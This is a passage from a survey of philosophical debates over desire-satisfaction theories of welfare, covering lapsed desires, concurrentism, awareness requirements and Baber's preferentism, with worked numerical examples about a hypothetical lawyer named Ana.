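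A theorist could instead hold that the later response determines welfare, and argue that this response is itself a kind of desire. Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, described two accounts of pleasure in the classical utilitarians. Jeremy Bentham thought that all pleasures share a feeling tone that can't be analysed further. On the other account, which Sumner traces back to James Mill, pleasures may have nothing in common except that people like them while they are having them. Mill wrote of a pleasurable sensation that "I like it prolonged". If finding a job good is partly wanting it to go on, then a desire still determines Ana's welfare, but it is one she has at 40. Sumner would presumably object that liking what one already has is not a desire, because desires are about the future. But wanting something to continue is also about the future, even if only the next moment.

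### Pleasant surprises

People also benefit from things they never wanted beforehand. Suppose a neighbour talks Ana into a choir rehearsal. She has never wanted to sing and goes out of politeness, but within an hour she loves it. According to Bykvist, Sumner uses pleasant surprises to argue against a narrower theory, on which only a person's aims and goals count. That theory would exclude all the agreeable things that happen to people unplanned. Bykvist agrees, but replies that achieving one's aims could still be *sufficient* for a benefit.

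The same examples are a problem for anyone who counts only earlier desires. An informed desire theorist may say that Ana would have wanted to sing if she had known what it was like. But I might also want caviar if I fully appreciated it, and it does me no good now. Both desires are merely hypothetical, but Ana likes singing when she does it and I can't stand caviar, which again suggests that the response is what matters.

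A better reply is that Ana's desire arises with the experience. On the way to the rehearsal she didn't want to sing, but while she is singing she wants to, and she is getting what she wants. The basic formula can count this as a benefit because it doesn't require the desire to come first. Very short pleasures are harder to explain this way. A good joke is over before anyone could form a wish for it to continue, so the theorist has to say that the listener's desire and her amusement begin together. That seems possible, unless one agrees with Sumner that every desire is for something in the future.

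Other desire theorists might say that Ana always wanted to enjoy herself, or to make something beautiful with other people, and that the choir satisfied this standing desire. This is often true, but it is less convincing when a friend's visit unexpectedly cheers up someone who is severely depressed and sincerely says that she wants nothing. A desire theorist could say that she was disposed to be drawn to company, and call that disposition a desire. But the main evidence for the disposition would be that the visit cheered her up, and then the desire does little to explain why the visit was good for her.

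Even if both replies failed, it would follow only that a person can benefit from something they had not wanted. A desire theorist would have to add other sources of welfare, but could still hold that getting what one wanted is always a benefit, other things equal.

### Welfare as authentic happiness

In the 1992 article, Sumner asked what was living and what was dead in hedonism. He found that Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Sidgwick all held that only welfare is desirable as an end, that welfare consists in happiness, and that happiness consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. In his 1996 book, Sumner roughly keeps the first two claims and drops the third. He treats welfare as the only basic ethical value and connects it closely with happiness, which he understands as a person's satisfaction with her life.

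Happiness of this kind can rest on a mistake, as it does for Kagan's deceived businessman. Sumner therefore requires it to be authentic, meaning both informed and autonomous. The autonomy condition is meant for people whose standards are not really their own, such as someone who has learned through long deprivation to be content with very little.

Sumner's first condition doesn't require a person's beliefs about her life to be true, or even justified. In a passage quoted in *A Critique of Sumner's Account of Welfare* (2010), he complains that requiring justification "presumes to dictate to individuals" how much falling short of an ideal should matter to them. He thinks they should decide this for themselves. Suppose two women's husbands are secretly unfaithful. If the first woman would be devastated to find out and the second wouldn't mind, only the first woman's happiness is inauthentic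 in his view.

This theory gives more intuitive results than the basic formula in most of the cases that troubled desire theorists. Ana does not benefit from a post she finds empty or no longer cares about. The climber does not benefit from Everest, and the choir benefits Ana from the first evening. In each case Sumner relies on an attitude the person has while living the life in question, so there is no gap between the attitude and its object. His theory also implies that the bail reform does nothing for Ana after her death, which will seem right to some people and wrong to others.

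Tupa (2010) thinks Sumner's account is seriously flawed. He argues that Sumner's own arguments, followed to their logical conclusion, support a slightly but significantly different position, and that the account has several counter-intuitive implications. One of his examples, which he takes from David Boonin, is a woman who never learns that someone raped her. Tupa thinks the rape clearly reduces her welfare. Sumner can reply that her happiness is no longer authentic if she would care about what happened. But this only takes away the value of happiness she has. If she was already miserable, she had no happiness to discount, yet the assault surely still harmed her.

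Tupa also asks what it means for a person to decide how much the missing information matters. He thinks a theory of welfare need not be a procedure for everyday decisions but should at least be able to guide someone in an ideal position to know the facts, and that on one reading Sumner's could not. Another reading seems to appeal to the person's desires. Tupa notes that this would let the theory cover infants and small children, who plausibly have desires but no concept of welfare. But Sumner would then face the problem he had raised for other theorists, of saying which desires count when they change.

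In *Authentic Happiness*, Bognar (2010) argues instead that Sumner's definition of authenticity commits him to an extreme form of subjectivism rather than a moderate one. The case of the two wives naturally raises this worry. If each woman's own priorities determine whether her ignorance matters, Sumner can't say that either has the wrong priorities unless she failed to form them autonomously.

Timing causes difficulties for Sumner too. Suppose a man's wife deceives him throughout his forties. At 45 he would have been devastated to learn of it, but he finds out at 60, when he no longer cares much about fidelity, and is barely bothered. Whether his happiness at 45 was authentic depends on which response Sumner uses. The obvious choice is how he would have responded at 45, because that is when he was happy. Sumner could generalise this and judge each period of a life by the attitudes the person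 had during it.

That rule is harder to apply to satisfaction with a life as a whole, because a person's view of the whole includes years she has already judged. At 30 a doctor may think her training ruined her twenties, and at 50 she may think it shaped her for the better, without having learned any new facts or come under anyone's influence. If only the attitudes she had in her twenties count towards the value of those years, her view of her life as a whole does not affect their value. If her latest view counts, a woman who turns bitter at 80 can remove the value of decades she was happy with at the time.

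## From 2002: counting only desires still held when their object arrives

A desire theorist can accept most of Sumner's examples and revise the theory so that a desire counts only if the person still holds it when its object arrives. Bykvist took a step towards this change in 2002 by objecting that Sumner's concept of desire is too narrow. People can favour present and past things as well as future ones, and if these attitudes count towards welfare, a person can want something and have it at the same time.

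Bykvist later gave a rough account of this broader attitude in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*. To favour something is to be positively oriented towards it in one's actions, feelings or judgments. Someone who favours her job may work to keep it, enjoy thinking about it or see it in a good light. People can also disfavour things or be indifferent to them, and talk of wanting tends to hide the difference. Most people want not to have a headache, but they are indifferent to an afternoon without one, so Bykvist wouldn't count it as a positive good in their lives.

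Bykvist also allowed that events after a person's death can benefit her. He thought Overvold went too far in requiring the person to exist when the thing she wants comes about, because that would exclude a wish to be buried in one's home village. He requires only that the thing could not come about unless she existed at some time. Ana's desire for bail reform fails even this test, since Parliament could reform the bail laws if she had never existed. But she may also have wanted to play a part in getting them reformed, and Bykvist thinks that succeeding in such an aim is enough to make a person better off. He cites Joel Feinberg, who has an interest in writing an excellent book himself, not merely in its existing. If Parliament acts because of Ana's campaign, her life can be better for it, even though she never hears of the vote.

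### Wanting a thing while one has it

In 2005 Heathwood required a desire and its object to overlap in time. If someone wants fame today and gets it tomorrow, when she no longer wants it, then on his view the desire was never satisfied. This is concurrentism, the view that a person benefits from a desire only while she has it and its object obtains. How much she benefits depends on how strong the desire is during the overlap and how long the overlap lasts, not on how long she waited.

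Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, tests the idea on a version of Brandt's birthday problem. Someone has wanted all his life to hear rock and roll on his fiftieth birthday, but a week beforehand his tastes change and he wants easy listening. Playing rock and roll anyway would not benefit him. Yet a theory can't count only what people want now. Someone may want to play pushpin today but want poetry from tomorrow on, and he is surely better off with poetry for the rest of his life than with one day of pushpin. Concurrentism gives the right answer in both cases, because it counts what the person has at each time if he wants it at that time. Heathwood defends a theory of actual desires, but a theory that counts only informed desires can adopt the same condition.

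Ana's lapsed desire now contributes nothing. She is a judge at 40 but no longer wants to be, so she no longer gets the 9 that the basic formula gave her. She also loses nothing at 40 if someone else gets the post. The bail reform contributes nothing either, assuming that the dead have no desires.

The disappointment case is less clear. Heathwood thinks a Dead Sea apple is something a person stops wanting once she has it. He once wanted Froot Loops, a sugary cereal he had loved as a child, but after one mouthful he didn't want another. If Ana stops wanting to be a judge that quickly, she gains little or nothing from her post. But she may still want to be a judge for its own sake while finding the work empty. Under concurrentism, she then benefits from a satisfied desire of strength 9 for as long as this lasts. Heathwood can reply that she also suffers losses, because he thinks being bored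 is partly wanting to be doing something else, so every tedious hearing frustrates a desire. These losses may outweigh the gain, but they don't remove it. Mariqueo-Russell, like Lauinger, concludes that requiring overlap does not solve the problem of disappointment.

Heathwood later narrowed the theory in a way that may help. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it, and holds that only genuine attraction matters to welfare. A judge who goes to court every morning out of habit may want her job only in the sense that she is disposed to keep it.

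### Belief and awareness

Concurrentism still implies that people benefit from things they never hear about. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease. Parfit strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers. It seems implausible that this makes Parfit's own life go better. Parfit proposed counting only desires about one's own life, but Heathwood thinks this leaves out too much that people care about. In the 2006 article he appeals to awareness instead. On the theory he prefers, a person benefits when she wants something for its own sake and believes at the same time that she has it.

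The belief need not be true. Heathwood's theory therefore replaces concurrentism's requirement that the person actually get what they want, rather than adding a belief condition to it. He describes how one could restore a truth condition, but he doesn't think the theory needs it. He also holds that being pleased about something just is wanting it for its own sake and believing one has it, so he regards his theory as a form of hedonism too.

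On this view, Ana, who throughout her twenties wants to be a judge at 40, gains from believing that she will be one, whether or not anyone ever appoints her. The post itself adds nothing to her welfare when it comes. While she is alive, she also gains from her confidence that Parliament will change the bail laws, and the vote after her death adds nothing. (Heathwood infers only that any duty to carry out the wishes of the dead must rest on something other than their welfare.) In the disappointment case, Ana can't want the post for its own sake and know that she has it without taking pleasure in having it. The man who finishes his father's boat and feels little when it floats looks like a counterexample. Heathwood would have to say that he is still pleased to have finished it, in the sense that he is in favour of having done so.

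Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, agrees that the person must be aware of getting what she wants, but also requires that she actually get it. If belief were enough, people could often improve their lives more easily by deceiving themselves than by pursuing what they want. He requires conscious knowledge, so a lucky guess is not enough. On his view, a person benefits at a time only if, at that time, she wants the thing, has it and is aware of both facts.

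His argument for overlap starts by applying the resonance constraint to each moment. Something benefits a person at a given time only if she is disposed to value it then, and the benefit must be proportional to how much she values it. Someone who wanted to be an astronaut as a child, but no longer does, gains nothing by becoming one now. Not wanting something is the same as wanting it with zero strength, so the benefit is also zero.

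A defender of lapsed desires can reject this reading of the constraint. Railton held that a person's good can't be alien to her, and it is hardly obvious that Ana's appointment is alien to her if she spent ten years wanting it. Forrester's reading gives a tidy theory in which benefit and desire occur at the same time, but someone who isn't already a concurrentist has little reason to insist on it.

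Forrester uses the case of an author living under a repressive regime to argue for requiring both overlap and awareness. The author wants nothing more than to publish his manuscript, and a friend smuggles it abroad and publishes it. In one version, he has stopped caring by the time the book appears, and the news leaves him indifferent. In another, he still cares but never hears the news. Forrester thinks that he benefits in neither. On this view, the knowledge also has to come while the desire lasts. Suppose you want a friend to get a promotion and she gets it, but by the time you find out, the two of you have quarreled and you no longer wish her well. Her promotion then doesn't benefit you.

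Forrester argues that overlap matters only to people who will be aware of it. He asks whether you would rather get what you want while you want it, or get it at some other time along with a dollar, if you would never find out whether you got it. He thinks you should take the dollar. He also says that if you were choosing for a friend who would never find out, nobody could complain about either decision. But a tenant whose landlord watches her through a hidden camera never complains either, and it doesn't follow that he has taken nothing from her.

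Forrester's conditions, like concurrentism, imply no benefit in the cases of Ana's lapsed desire and the bail reform. In the disappointment case, Forrester agrees with Heathwood that nobody can be aware of getting what she wants for its own sake without being pleased. On this view, if Ana finds nothing good in her post, she must have stopped wanting it.

### Desires about the past

Suppose a widow wants her husband to have died without pain, and he did, last spring. She has the desire now, but his death is over. On a plain reading of concurrentism, the two never overlap and she gains nothing, although few things may matter more to her. Heathwood admitted in 2006 that concurrence was not perfectly clear for desires like this. He didn't try to clarify it, because the theory he preferred gives a simple answer, which is that the widow benefits as long as she has this desire and believes that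 he died without pain.

A concurrentist may reply that what the widow wants is true now, since it is and will remain a fact that her husband died without pain. To assess this reply, we need Forrester's distinction between tensed and tenseless propositions. A tensed proposition, such as "the cat is on the mat", can change from true to false. A tenseless one, such as "the cat is on the mat at noon on a certain day", is true at all times if it is ever true. If the widow wants something tenseless, it is true for as long as she wants it.

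But the same then applies to Ana. At 20 she wants to be a judge in the year she turns 40. If she will be one, it is already true when she is 20 that she is a judge in that year, so her desire overlaps with its object for ten years before she loses it. Concurrentism implies that she benefits, so it no longer excludes lapsed desires. Forrester grants that concurrentism is distinctive only if desires have tensed contents, because with tenseless contents it becomes the view that people benefit whenever they have a desire that is satisfied at some time.

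Tensed contents don't distinguish the widow's desire from Ana's either. "He died without pain" is true now, and "I will be a judge at 40" is also true when Ana is 20. A concurrentist who wants to count only the widow's desire needs another difference between them. Awareness could be that difference, because the widow can find out how her husband died, while Ana can only hope to become a judge. This is probably the best reason for a concurrentist to add the awareness requirement. But it has the awkward result that if Ana could learn for certain at 20 that she would be a judge at 40, she would start to benefit at once from a post she was not going to want.

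### Harms nobody discovers

Requiring awareness implies that undiscovered wrongs, such as an affair the husband never learns about, do not in themselves reduce welfare. Many desire theorists gave up hedonism because it has the same implication, but Heathwood accepts it. He thinks a deceived life can contain a great deal of welfare, and that people rate it low because it does badly in other ways, such as dignity or achievement.

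Forrester's theory does better here because he requires the person's belief to be true. A man benefits from his wife's faithfulness if he knows of it, but not from a false belief that she is faithful. The affair therefore deprives the husband of a benefit even if he never finds out, and the hidden camera does the same to the tenant. But the exile who has no news of his children gains nothing when their lives go well, even though his case was one of the reasons for dropping the experience requirement.

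In *Hidden Desires*, Yu (2022) tests the requirement on two businessmen who want love and respect but have no opinion about whether they get them. Only one of them is loved and respected by the people around him. His life seems better, but neither Heathwood nor Forrester can say so, because neither man believes that he has what he wants.

Forrester, by contrast, describes a case that seems to support an awareness requirement. A woman gets everything she wants but is convinced that she gets none of it. Every day is miserable for her, and it would be strange to call her perfectly well off. Yu can explain this without such a requirement. People generally want to know whether they have got what they wanted, and her ignorance repeatedly frustrates this further desire.

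Forrester thinks this explanation gets the amounts of welfare wrong. Suppose two people in different universes each want the number of atoms in their universe to be prime, with a strength of 10, and want to know whether it is, with a strength of 1. Neither will ever find out. If the number is prime in only one of the universes, the person there has a welfare of 9 (10 − 1) and the other has −11 (−10 − 1). Forrester finds it incredible that either is better off than the other. He also points out that a dog that wants its owner home gains nothing while the owner is hiding in the bathroom, even though the dog has no concept of knowledge and so can't want to know whether its owner is home.

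The dog is a good example, but the atoms may be a misleading one, because hardly anyone can imagine caring that much about a prime number. If we replace the atoms with the exile's children, who flourish in one case and starve in the other, a gap of 20 no longer seems absurd. The intuition that Forrester attributes to the person's ignorance may instead come from the oddity of the desire.

### How strong the desire was, and for how long

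Mariqueo-Russell uses the term "simple concurrentism" for the view that the value of getting what you want depends only on how strongly you want it when you get it. For example, a woman wants to finish a book for ten years, with a strength of 8 for the first nine years and 2 in the tenth, when she is tired of it. If she finishes it at the end of the tenth year, finishing is worth 2 to her on this view, but it would have been worth 8 a year earlier. If a driver in a rage wants to shout at another motorist with a strength of 9, shouting is worth more to him than finishing the book would be to her at either time.

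One could reply that the desires people have in a fit of rage are weaker than they feel, while settled desires are stronger. Mariqueo-Russell agrees that the strength of a desire can differ from the intensity of the feeling. For example, people strongly want to keep their jobs but rarely notice this desire until their jobs are in danger. He doesn't think this solves the problem, because large swings in strength may be rarer than they seem, but the real ones would still have too much effect.

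Simple concurrentism also has to deal with desires that change while they are being satisfied. Heathwood suggested in 2005 treating desires as lasting only an instant or a very brief interval, each with a single strength, so that a long satisfaction is a series of short ones. Mariqueo-Russell objects that this favours activities over achievements. If the intervals last a second, a ninety-minute football match contains 5,400 satisfied desires, while reaching the summit of Everest contains one. A climber can stay glad for years that she reached the top, which would make up some of the difference, but someone who achieves her life's ambition shortly before she dies has little time left to be glad of it.

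Mariqueo-Russell replaces the final strength with two principles. His averaging principle uses the average strength of the desire over the whole time the person has it. The book is then worth 7.4, the average of nine years at 8 and one year at 2. On his longevity principle, the benefit also increases with the length of time she has the desire, though each further year should add less than the one before, so that faint lifelong wishes don't outweigh everything else. He doesn't specify how quickly the additions shrink. Suppose that a satisfied desire is worth its average strength however briefly the person has it, plus half that amount for the first year, a quarter for the second, an eighth for the third and so on. The driver's shout is still worth about 9, and a desire of strength 5 to learn a language, satisfied after five years, is worth about 9.8.

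One worry is that people could improve their lives by putting things off. Mariqueo-Russell accepts this for some desires. If you want to climb Everest at some point before you die, the desire may become more a part of who you are over the years, and waiting may make the climb worth more. But if you are thirsty, you want water now, and every minute without it frustrates that desire, which counts against the delay.

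He also considers the objection that a desire's strength when its object arrives should matter at least slightly more than its strength at other times. Suppose one desire grows steadily from 3 to 9 by the time its object arrives, and another fades steadily from 9 to 3 over the same period. Both average 6, so the averaging principle treats them alike. Many people will think the person whose desire has grown benefits more.

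The new principles don't by themselves decide what happens to a lapsed desire. Ana wanted to be a judge with a strength of 9 for the whole ten years that she wanted it, so the average is 9, and her appointment benefits her unless the theorist also requires overlap. Mariqueo-Russell stays neutral about whether to add that requirement. Adding it makes the benefit drop abruptly when a desire ends. Suppose that Ana's desire had lasted from 20 to 40, at a strength of 9 for nineteen years and 1 in the last. The average is 8.6, so losing most of the desire in the final year lowers the benefit by only 0.4. But if the rest of the desire vanishes the night before she takes the oath, the benefit falls from 8.6 to zero. It is hard to believe that losing the last trace of a desire could make so much difference. A theorist can avoid this drop by going back to the final strength, or by letting lapsed desires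 count.

### When each life brings its own desires

Concurrentism can leave a person without a settled ranking of her options, because what she wants may depend on which one she takes. Bykvist's charge of incoherence rests on two principles that a desire theorist would naturally accept. Ana's choice between becoming a judge and a musician shows how they conflict. Positive numbers measure how much she would favour a life, and negative numbers how much she would disfavour it.

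| | The judge's life | The musician's life |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's attitudes if she becomes a judge | 0 | −2 |
| Ana's attitudes if she becomes a musician | 8 | 6 |

It seems right that a life is good for Ana if she would favour it while leading it. That makes the musician's life good for her (6) and the judge's life not good for her (0), so she can't be better off as a judge. It also seems right that if she would prefer one life to another whichever of them she led, the preferred life is better for her. As a judge, she would rate the judge's life 0 and the musician's −2, and as a musician, she would rate them 8 and 6, so she is better off as a judge.

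Bykvist gives up the principle about preferences. He compares how Ana would feel about each life while leading it, 0 as a judge and 6 as a musician, and concludes that she is better off as a musician. This assumes that we can compare the strength of her attitudes in different possible lives, which he recognises is controversial. He argues that any regret she would have as a musician about not becoming a judge should not be subtracted from the 6, because the 6 measures her attitude to her life as a whole and already includes that regret.

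His approach also gives an answer when every choice leads to second thoughts, as in the example that opens *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?* (2010). You know that if you marry you will prefer being single, and that if you stay single you will prefer being married. You can't decide by asking what you will actually prefer, because you would already have to know which option you were going to choose. Bykvist thinks you should ask how much you would favour each life if you were living it.

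Better information removes these conflicts when a person wants something only if she will go on wanting it. Bykvist thinks ideals are different. He wants to be honest in the future, and he wants this even for a future in which he has become dishonest and no longer cares. Ana's wish to be on the bench at 40 could be such an ideal.

To keep his argument simple, Bykvist assumes that a person's attitudes never change within each possible life. So he doesn't say what to do about Ana as first described, who would give one answer at 20 and another at 40 if asked how she feels about the career she has in that life. According to Mariqueo-Russell, Bykvist addressed changes over time in 2003, when he tentatively suggested that a preference matters more morally the longer it lasts, but only if it exists at the same time as its object. On that view, Ana's ten years of wanting to be a judge would still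 not count.

### Giving someone new desires

If a person benefits from having something while she wants it, one can help her by getting her what she wants or by getting her to want what she has. Yu discusses an example from Dorsey's 2019 article. Faith is an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last set of tests and become one, or take a pill that would permanently replace this desire with an equally strong desire to be a pilot, which she already is. Because the desires are equally strong, concurrentism appears to imply that she would benefit equally either way. Most people think that, for her own sake, she should take the tests.

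Dorsey's solution is to separate how well off Faith will be from what she has self-interested reason to do. Her reasons depend on what she wants independently of the choice she is making. She wants to be an astronaut and would want to be a pilot only if she took the pill, so she has reason to take the tests even though the pill would leave her just as well off.

Yu objects that people sometimes have a self-interested reason to change what they want. A man who badly wants to be taller can't change his height, and he would be much better off if he were content with it. Yu thinks the example of Faith misleads us because it leaves out other desires she probably has, such as a desire not to have her mind altered artificially and a desire to keep the desires central to who she is. The pill would frustrate these.

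Mariqueo-Russell doubts that hidden desires fully explain why people don't acquire desires that are easy to satisfy. Exchanging an expensive hobby for a cheap one threatens nobody's identity, yet people rarely see any reason to acquire a taste merely because they could satisfy it. He concludes that self-interest is not only a matter of having as much welfare as possible. He quotes Brian Barry, who wrote in 1989 that the value of satisfying wants doesn't oblige anyone to create easily satisfied ones. He also finds another reply in both Barry and Dietz, that people have a self-interested reason to acquire such desires, but the value of being the author of one's own life often outweighs it.

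On this reply, new satisfied desires still benefit people, which is hard to deny. Suppose Ana's brother hypnotises her into wanting a rare edition of a poem. Once she wants it, giving her the book is surely good for her. It would also be good for her if her sister, who knew about the hypnosis but couldn't stop it, had ordered the book the week before. If the book does Ana good because she wants it, it is hard to see how having both the desire and the book could leave her no better off than having neither. Christoph Fehige holds that frustrated desires harm people while satisfied ones merely avoid the harm, but this implies that someone who gets everything she wants is no better off than if she had never been born.

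Creating desires isn't always sinister. The neighbour who talked Ana into the choir gave her a new desire along with its satisfaction, and he did her some good. Bykvist's headache example suggests a limit, because if you make someone averse to a thing and then keep it away from her, you give her nothing she favours.

Faith's pill differs from the choir because it removes a desire. For a concurrentist, her wish to be an astronaut stops mattering once she has lost it, but on the basic formula it remains a frustrated desire. That formula gives her 0 if she takes the pill, 9 for being a pilot minus 9 for never becoming an astronaut, and 9 if she takes the tests. A theorist who counts lapsed desires can therefore explain why Faith should take the tests without appealing to hidden desires or to a separate account of her reasons. But that theorist must also say that Brandt's fifty-year-old loses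 something by not spending his birthday on a roller coaster.

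## 2010: Baber's reply that getting what one wants is a benefit, other things equal

H. E. Baber replied to Sumner in her chapter "Ex Ante Desire and Post Hoc Satisfaction" (2010). Concurrentists had added a condition to the desire theory so that it no longer implied a benefit when a desire had lapsed. Baber kept the theory without that condition, accepted that the people in all of Sumner's cases benefit, and tried to show that this is less odd than it sounds. On her view, Brandt's fifty-year-old gains something if he spends his birthday on a roller coaster, although he lost the wish to do so decades ago.

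The title contrasts the desire a person has beforehand with the contentment she may feel afterwards. Baber thinks this contentment is not very important to a desire theory. Even if getting what we want leaves us unsatisfied, we are better off for having got it.

### The argument from unfelt harms

Baber begins with the reason many people had for giving up hedonism, which is that things a person never feels, such as the undiscovered affair, can harm or benefit her. Sumner accepts the experience requirement himself, but he meant his objection about the time gap to work even against someone who rejects it. Baber can therefore use unfelt harms in her reply, which runs roughly as follows:

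1. Some states of affairs harm or benefit a person although she feels no different because of them.
2. So a person can benefit from something without feeling satisfied by it.
3. So the fact that she doesn't feel satisfied can't show that she hasn't benefited.
4. Other things equal, a person benefits when something she wanted comes about.
5. In each of Sumner's cases, something the person wanted comes about.
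6. So in each of them she benefits, other things equal.

One can accept the first three steps without holding a desire theory. An objective list theorist who thinks that friendship is good for people can agree that a man is worse off if his friends secretly despise him. Mariqueo-Russell, in his 2025 article *Dead Sea Apple Cases of Disappointment*, mentions another kind of case that supports these steps. Depression can prevent people from feeling any satisfaction when they get what they wanted, yet they plausibly still benefit. If a court clears a depressed woman's name, as she had long hoped, and she feels no better, the verdict has surely still done her some good.

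People also pursue things from which they expect no felt satisfaction. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, describe someone who works to make her name live on after her death. She feels satisfied only when she believes she has reached her goal, so she gets no such feeling while she works, and she knows she will feel nothing once she is dead. Her desire is evidently for her name to survive, not for a feeling. This supports Baber's distinction between satisfying a desire and satisfying the person who has it, but it doesn't show that satisfying the desire is good for her.

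That claim enters only at step 4, which is the disputed part of the desire theory. The unfelt harms remove one reason for denying the claim, but they don't establish it.

### Lapsed desires, death and disappointment

According to Meyer, Baber explains all three kinds of case in the same way, by saying that a desire is satisfied even though nobody feels satisfied. Ana therefore gains from becoming a judge at 40, even though she stopped caring at 30, if her desire was unconditional. She also gains if she still wants the post but then finds the work empty.

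On Baber's view, the bail reform benefits Ana too. According to Frederick Choo's *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, Baber holds that a person benefits when the desired thing comes about, even if the person doesn't exist at that time. Ana would therefore become better off two years after her death, on the day Parliament votes. Choo points out that a desired thing can also come about before the person is born. If a man wants his great-grandmother to have survived a shipwreck, and she did, then on this view he benefited in a year when none of his grandparents had yet been born. Choo thinks this is why philosophers rarely discuss the view.

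Some things can sensibly be said to be true of a person when she no longer exists. Discussing another chapter in the same collection, on the harm of death, Meyer notes that many philosophers accept that a dead person can be famous, but deny that anything can have a mass of one kilogram at a time when it doesn't exist. He says that a defender of posthumous harm has to show that being harmed is more like being famous. Baber has to show the same about being better off. Fame depends on what other people think, and they can go on thinking it after the person dies. But "better off" seems to describe how Ana herself is doing, and she no longer exists.

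Baber didn't need to accept this much to answer Sumner. She could have said that the vote makes Ana's life as a whole better for her, without saying that Ana is better off on that day. So a reader who can't believe that non-existent people benefit can still accept that posthumous satisfaction counts towards welfare.

### What "other things equal" concedes

"Other things equal" sometimes means "normally". Other things equal, a struck match lights, but not if it is wet. If Baber's principle meant only that getting what one wants normally benefits people, Sumner could accept it and treat his cases as exceptions. Baber needs the stronger reading, on which satisfying a desire always contributes something to welfare, and "other things equal" sets aside whatever else comes with satisfying it.

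Mariqueo-Russell quotes a case from Lauinger. Dennis wants to work at a certain law firm, gets the job and hates it. Suppose getting the job in itself makes his life 5 units better than missing out would have. But the job also brings long hours, tedium and evenings away from his children, which together make his life 8 units worse.

effect of the job on Dennis's welfare = 5 − 8 = −3

Dennis would have been better off if the firm had turned him down. Baber can accept this, and she can agree that a friend who foresaw it all should have talked him out of applying. She claims only that the 5 belongs in the sum. If Dennis had ended up with equally bad hours, tedium and evenings at a firm he had never wanted to join, the result would have been −8.

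(The 5 is the whole difference between getting the job and not getting it. On the basic formula, which subtracts the strength of frustrated desires, a desire of strength 2.5 would make that difference, because missing out would cost Dennis 2.5 and getting the job gives him 2.5. If his desire had a strength of 5, getting the job would be worth 10 more to him than missing out, and he would be better off overall despite the 8.)

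Heathwood drew the same distinction in 2005. He called something intrinsically bad for a person if a life containing it is worse for her than an otherwise identical life without it. It is bad for her all things considered if the life she would lead with it is worse for her than the life she would lead without it. The definitions for good things are parallel. Dennis's job is therefore intrinsically good for him but bad for him all things considered.

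Heathwood describes a man who knows he needs to see a dentist but can't face the drilling. Staying at home gives him what he wants, but he then gets toothache and has to eat soft food. To separate the satisfaction from its effects, Heathwood supposes that the man will die straight after the time of the appointment whatever he does. It is then plainly better for him to skip it and spend his last minutes on something he wants to do. Heathwood also describes someone who buys a haircutting gadget after watching late-night advertisements. If he is still glad of it when it arrives, Heathwood thinks it does him some good, even if buying it broke his budget.

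But these examples don't give Baber much support. The man who avoids the drill also avoids pain, and the man with the gadget enjoys owning it, so a hedonist would reach the same verdicts. If we set aside the toothache, something remains that anyone can recognise as good. If we set aside the bad effects in Sumner's cases, all that remains is a satisfied desire without enjoyment, and the dispute is about whether that is good for anyone.

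Heathwood doesn't use the distinction to defend Dead Sea apples as benefits, because he thinks the desire has vanished by the time the person gets what they wanted. In the same article, he says that the theory he is defending is probably false because of remote desires, such as Parfit's wish that a sick stranger recover, rather than defective ones. The stranger's recovery has no bad effects on Parfit, so Heathwood can't use such effects to explain why we doubt that it benefits Parfit.

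"Other things equal" could also protect the principle from any possible counterexample. Whenever getting what someone wanted seems to do her no good, a defender could say that some other effect cancelled the benefit. To prevent this, a desire theorist has to say which other things count, and the natural answer is the person's other desires. It then matters whether people can be disappointed by what they wanted when none of their other desires has suffered. Mariqueo-Russell separates cases of this kind from the ordinary ones, in which someone gets what she wanted but minds what she lost as a result. Baber's qualification is all a desire theorist needs for the ordinary cases, but it doesn't apply when no other desire has suffered.

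### Preferences that need no yearning

In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) gives a fuller account of her view, which she calls preferentism. She is responding to philosophers such as Martha Nussbaum, who argue that poor women in the Global South often adapt their preferences to deprivation, so satisfying those preferences is a bad guide to how well they are doing. Baber thinks most of these women never lost their preference for a better life, but stopped yearning for one because they reasonably thought they couldn't have it.

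On Baber's account, preferring one thing to another means being disposed to choose it after due deliberation and with all the relevant information. A preference needn't feel like anything, and people can be wrong about what they prefer. In Aesop's fable, the fox can't reach the grapes, decides they are sour and stops wanting them. Baber thinks he preferred them all along, because he would jump for them if they came within reach. She describes herself as a dieter who no longer craves cheese and walks past it to the vegetables. She would choose a treatment that let her eat cheese without gaining weight, so she would be better off with the treatment than she is with her cravings under control.

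The dieter's case shows how Baber uses "all other things being equal". People choose between bundles, and the dieter's cheese comes in a bundle with extra weight. The dieter prefers the bundle with vegetables, but it doesn't follow that she prefers vegetables to cheese. If the two bundles differed only in which food they contained, she would prefer the one with cheese.

Preferentism is also a theory of what makes a person *better* off and, as Baber says explicitly, not of what makes someone well off. A woman may stay with a violent husband because she believes that she would otherwise be homeless, and she prefers staying to living on the street. If she is right about her options, she is better off staying, but her life is still bad. Similarly, Baber can say that Dennis gains something from his job without suggesting that things are going well for him. Some people may resist Baber's verdicts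 because they hear "she benefited" as "she is doing fine".

Fewer desires also count as lapsed on Baber's account of preference. Perhaps Ana no longer thinks about becoming a judge because she has a busy practice and assumes that nobody will appoint her. If she would accept an offer at once, she still prefers to be a judge, and her appointment satisfies a preference she has now. But Ana as first described is indifferent, so she wouldn't choose the post over another that was just as good in other ways. On a theory that counts only present preferences, the appointment doesn't benefit her.

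Baber agrees that preferences can really change. In 1973, robbers held several employees of a Stockholm bank in its vault, and one of the hostages begged the prime minister to let her leave with the robbers. Before the robbery she had presumably wanted bank robbers caught. If Baber's verdict on lapsed desires holds for preferences too, then the police benefited the hostages by arresting the robbers, because the hostages used to want such people arrested. Most people would agree that the rescue was good for the hostages, but would probably cite their safety, or the views they were likely to return to, rather than the views they had held a week earlier.

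In a footnote to the 2017 article, Baber writes that any account of this kind must take preference to mean informed preference. If Dennis would have turned the job down had he known what it was like, getting it did not satisfy a preference that counts. Her claim about disappointment then covers only people who would still have wanted the thing had they known all the facts, such as the man who finishes his father's boat. These cases are fewer and less paradoxical than the chapter's general claim suggests.

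### Whether this answers Sumner

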